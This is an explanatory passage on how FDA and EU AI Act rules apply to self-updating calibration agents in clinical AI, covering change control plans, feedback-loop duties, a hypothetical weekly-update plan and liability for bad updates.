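The law may not allow a manufacturer to use an update procedure, even when a hospital has good evidence for it. Regulators assess a particular version of medical software, and a calibration agent keeps changing the software. US law lets a manufacturer get some changes approved in advance. The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea, but the relevant duties won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Both sets of rules cover what manufacturers must document and test, so they provide little evidence on whether updated scores help patients.

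### When a score counts as a medical device

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets that exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be exempt, software must meet four conditions. The first, as summarised in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, is that it doesn't process medical images or signals. It must also work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

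The hypothetical pneumonia system is a device because it processes chest X-rays. Software that estimates risk from ordinary records is harder to classify. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, another legal briefing, gives the example of software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results. Such software can be exempt, but it becomes a regulated device if it uses unvalidated inputs or predicts an imminent event. By that reasoning, a sepsis alarm would be a device.

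Until January 2026, FDA guidance stated that software giving a risk score for a specific disease failed one of the four conditions for exemption from the device rules. The new version drops that statement, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), but this doesn't make every risk score exempt. The FDA also chose not to enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, though FDA Law Blog notes that the agency could reverse that choice.

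A calibration agent may make the exemption harder to get. A doctor can look at the findings behind a diagnosis of pneumonia, but to review why the confidence score fell from 0.90 to 0.86, she would need the outcomes of earlier patients. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* warns companies to expect regulation if their software obscures its logic. If a self-adjusting score is exempt, the FDA won't review its update rule, so any checks are up to the vendor and the hospital.

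### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 allows an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

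The agency explained what it expects in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and its current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is. A plan has three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. They must stay within the device's intended use, so a plan could cover rescaling the confidence in a pneumonia diagnosis but not adding a diagnosis of lung cancer.
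2. The *modification protocol* covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and then of all the changes together.

The FDA's 2024 guidance explicitly covers changes that software makes automatically, called continuous learning. The FDA considers these changes more complex, suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change, and recommends discussing such changes with the agency before applying. StarFish Medical, an engineering company, also lists automatic updates in its summary of the 2025 version. The guidance allows different changes at different hospitals if the plan describes the local conditions that justify them. Updates can be yearly, continuous or anything in between.

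Several of the recommendations address problems that calibration agents are prone to. Testing each new version against both the original device and the latest version makes it harder for a series of slightly worse updates to pass. If an update fails its test because of the planned change, the manufacturer has to record the failure and not implement the update. An appendix lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including how they will prevent tampering with the data, whether the labels and the software tend to make the same mistakes, and when they will return to an earlier version. None is about whether acting on the output changes the outcomes that later versions learn from, which is how the thousand patients at 40% risk lost their treatment.

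Once the plan is in place, the FDA does not intend to re-review changes that follow it. A manufacturer that departs from the plan can face seizure of the product or a court injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. If a plan fixed MARGIN's learning rate at 0.04, for example, the manufacturer probably couldn't raise it to 0.08 during a pandemic without a new submission.

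The guidance gives only hypothetical examples and doesn't identify any authorised device that updates itself without human review, though one may exist. The FDA recommends that the public summary of a device describe its plan, so a hospital can check the summary to see whether a particular product updates automatically.

### What the FDA may ask of generative AI

A language model's performance can drift even when the manufacturer hasn't released an update. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for comments until 19 October.

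In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) describes a framework that rates risk by the software's autonomy, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A calibration agent that only changes a number on a screen would probably rate low on autonomy. The same agent might rate much higher if answers scored above 0.80 took effect without a clinician seeing them, because each update would then change how much the system does alone.

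The paper suggests monitoring products after sale by periodically repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for declining performance. The clinicians' reviews would be the most useful of these for a confidence score, provided the sample is random. A benchmark with fixed questions can show that the model has changed, but not whether a score of 0.90 is still right for this month's patients. Katten adds that manufacturers may have to monitor the general-purpose model their product is built on as well as their own software.

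The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about devices before sale if they are monitored more closely afterwards. That could make it easier to authorise a calibration agent, whose later scores nobody can test in advance. Lenz, who advises device companies on regulation, notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA says the paper is not draft guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that responses to the paper would inform future guidance.

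### Europe's rules on feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act deals with feedback more directly than the FDA's plan guidance does. It covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take measures against any such loops that remain. This description fits well with a pneumonia score that is too high and leads doctors to order fewer scans, so that its mistakes go unnoticed. It fits the case of the thousand patients less clearly, because the original score of 40% was correct and the problem came from the treatment it prompted.

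Article 43 of the EU AI Act is the nearest European equivalent to the American plan. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, the 2024 text exempts changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The Act was amended in July 2026, so before relying on the original wording, manufacturers should check both articles in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the full text.

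The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. A European hospital that buys a self-adjusting score in late 2026 therefore can't yet rely on the Act's feedback-loop duty to protect its patients.

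The Omnibus exempted industrial AI but not medical devices, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026). MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, had lobbied for manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Instead, they will have to comply with both device law and the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only devices whose makers can certify them without outside assessment, such as some in the lowest risk class, may avoid the Act's high-risk category. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally in a higher class.

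LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that could still change this by moving medical devices to a different section of the Act. Device law would then become the main source of AI requirements for them, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The commentary also discusses a narrower definition of "safety component" in the Omnibus deal, which could exclude functions that only assist users and whose failure wouldn't endanger health. A vendor might claim that a confidence score is such a function, but the claim would be weak wherever staff use the score to decide which answers to check, since a faulty score could let a missed diagnosis go unnoticed.

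Until 2028, the relevant rules are the device rules of 2017. Under these rules, an independent organisation called a *notified body* assesses all but the lowest-risk software before sale, and also assesses substantial changes to it. The rules contain no general exception for changes specified in advance, so even after Article 43 takes effect for devices, a manufacturer would still need to settle with its notified body whether weekly rescaling requires approval under device law.

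In 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published five principles for change control plans. One is that a plan should be focused and bounded, which would rule out general permission to keep improving the scores.

### An agent that rescales scores every week

Suppose a vendor sells the pneumonia system to 50 American hospitals, with a calibration agent that refits a two-number Platt correction at each hospital every Monday. Because new scores can change which answers clinicians review, the vendor would probably need a plan. It might look like this, with invented limits:

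| Part of the plan | What the vendor could specify |
|---|---|
| Change | A weekly refit of the slope and shift at each hospital, with the slope always positive; no change to the model |
| Limits | No score moves by more than 0.02 a week, or by more than 0.05 since a person last approved the scores |
| Reason for local versions | Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and how common pneumonia is |
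| Labels | Follow-up scans, a random audit of 5% of answers, a fixed waiting time and a fixed rule for unresolved cases |
| Test | Brier score and calibration on audited answers, compared with the original and latest versions, overall and in named patient groups |
| Failed test | Record the result and keep the current version |
| Release | The version and date next to each score, a notice to doctors, and a trigger for returning to an earlier version |
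| Impact | The effect on which answers clinicians review, the risk from selective feedback, and the combined effect of a year's updates |

The test an update must pass is the hardest part to get right. At 20 cases a day, each hospital produces 140 answers a week, and a 5% audit checks seven of them. A sample of seven gives an accuracy near 0.90 a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so almost any update could pass or fail by luck. Pooling the audits from all 50 hospitals would give 350 answers a week and narrow the margin to about 3 points, but the average could then hide a bad update at one hospital.

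Repeated testing also produces false positives. With 2,600 updates a year across the 50 hospitals, about 130 would pass at the 5% significance level even if none improved the scores. No clinician could carefully review 50 updates every Monday, either.

A more defensible plan would let the agent calculate a correction every week but release it only after a hospital had collected enough new audited answers. Waiting for 140 answers would take 20 weeks and give a margin of about 5 points. The FDA's guidance allows weekly local updates in principle, but a vendor would struggle to produce evidence for each one with so few cases. Automated decisions could resemble those of AEGIS, with a person handling borderline cases.

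### Who answers for a bad update

In the US, the manufacturer is responsible to the FDA for every update, including one the software made without anyone's approval. If an update follows the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission, but it must still monitor the device and deal with any harm. It keeps this responsibility even if it bought the underlying model from another company. The discussion paper considers letting developers of general-purpose models file technical information with the agency, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device makers would themselves still have to show that their products are safe and effective.

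The vendor's compliance depends on hospital staff, because they supply the labels. Suppose one of the 50 hospitals is short of staff and stops the random audits. The FDA counts it as a deviation when a plan is not followed or can't be followed, so the vendor would have to stop the updates at that hospital or risk breaking the law. The contract should therefore state who does the audits, how quickly the hospital must report missing ones, and who can switch the agent off.

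A hospital that changes the agent itself may take on the provider's duties, because the 2024 text of the AI Act transfers them to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. Raising the review threshold within the manufacturer's allowed range would probably not count as a substantial modification, but replacing the update rule might. Who would have to compensate an injured patient depends on liability law, the contract and what the doctor did with the score, not on these rules alone.

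### What authorisation doesn't show

Few authorised devices have any published evidence that they help patients. In a review in *PLOS Digital Health*, Lunde (2026) searched for registered trials and publications on each of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
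| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Companies led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, and the trials mostly measured accuracy. One reason so few devices are tested for clinical benefits is the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but doesn't have to show independently that patients do better.

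A hospital can't take authorisation as evidence that a device improves patients' health. But the figures don't show that the other devices are untested or harmful. Manufacturers often test accuracy on past cases without registering a trial, and the searches may have missed some studies. A tool that sharpens a scan may also not need a trial that measures deaths.

For a device with a calibration agent, authorisation proves even less about the confidence score a doctor sees. The FDA will have assessed the original scores and the procedure for changing them. After a year of weekly updates, the doctor could be looking at the fifty-second revision of the scores, which the FDA has never seen and which may differ from the revision in use at another hospital.
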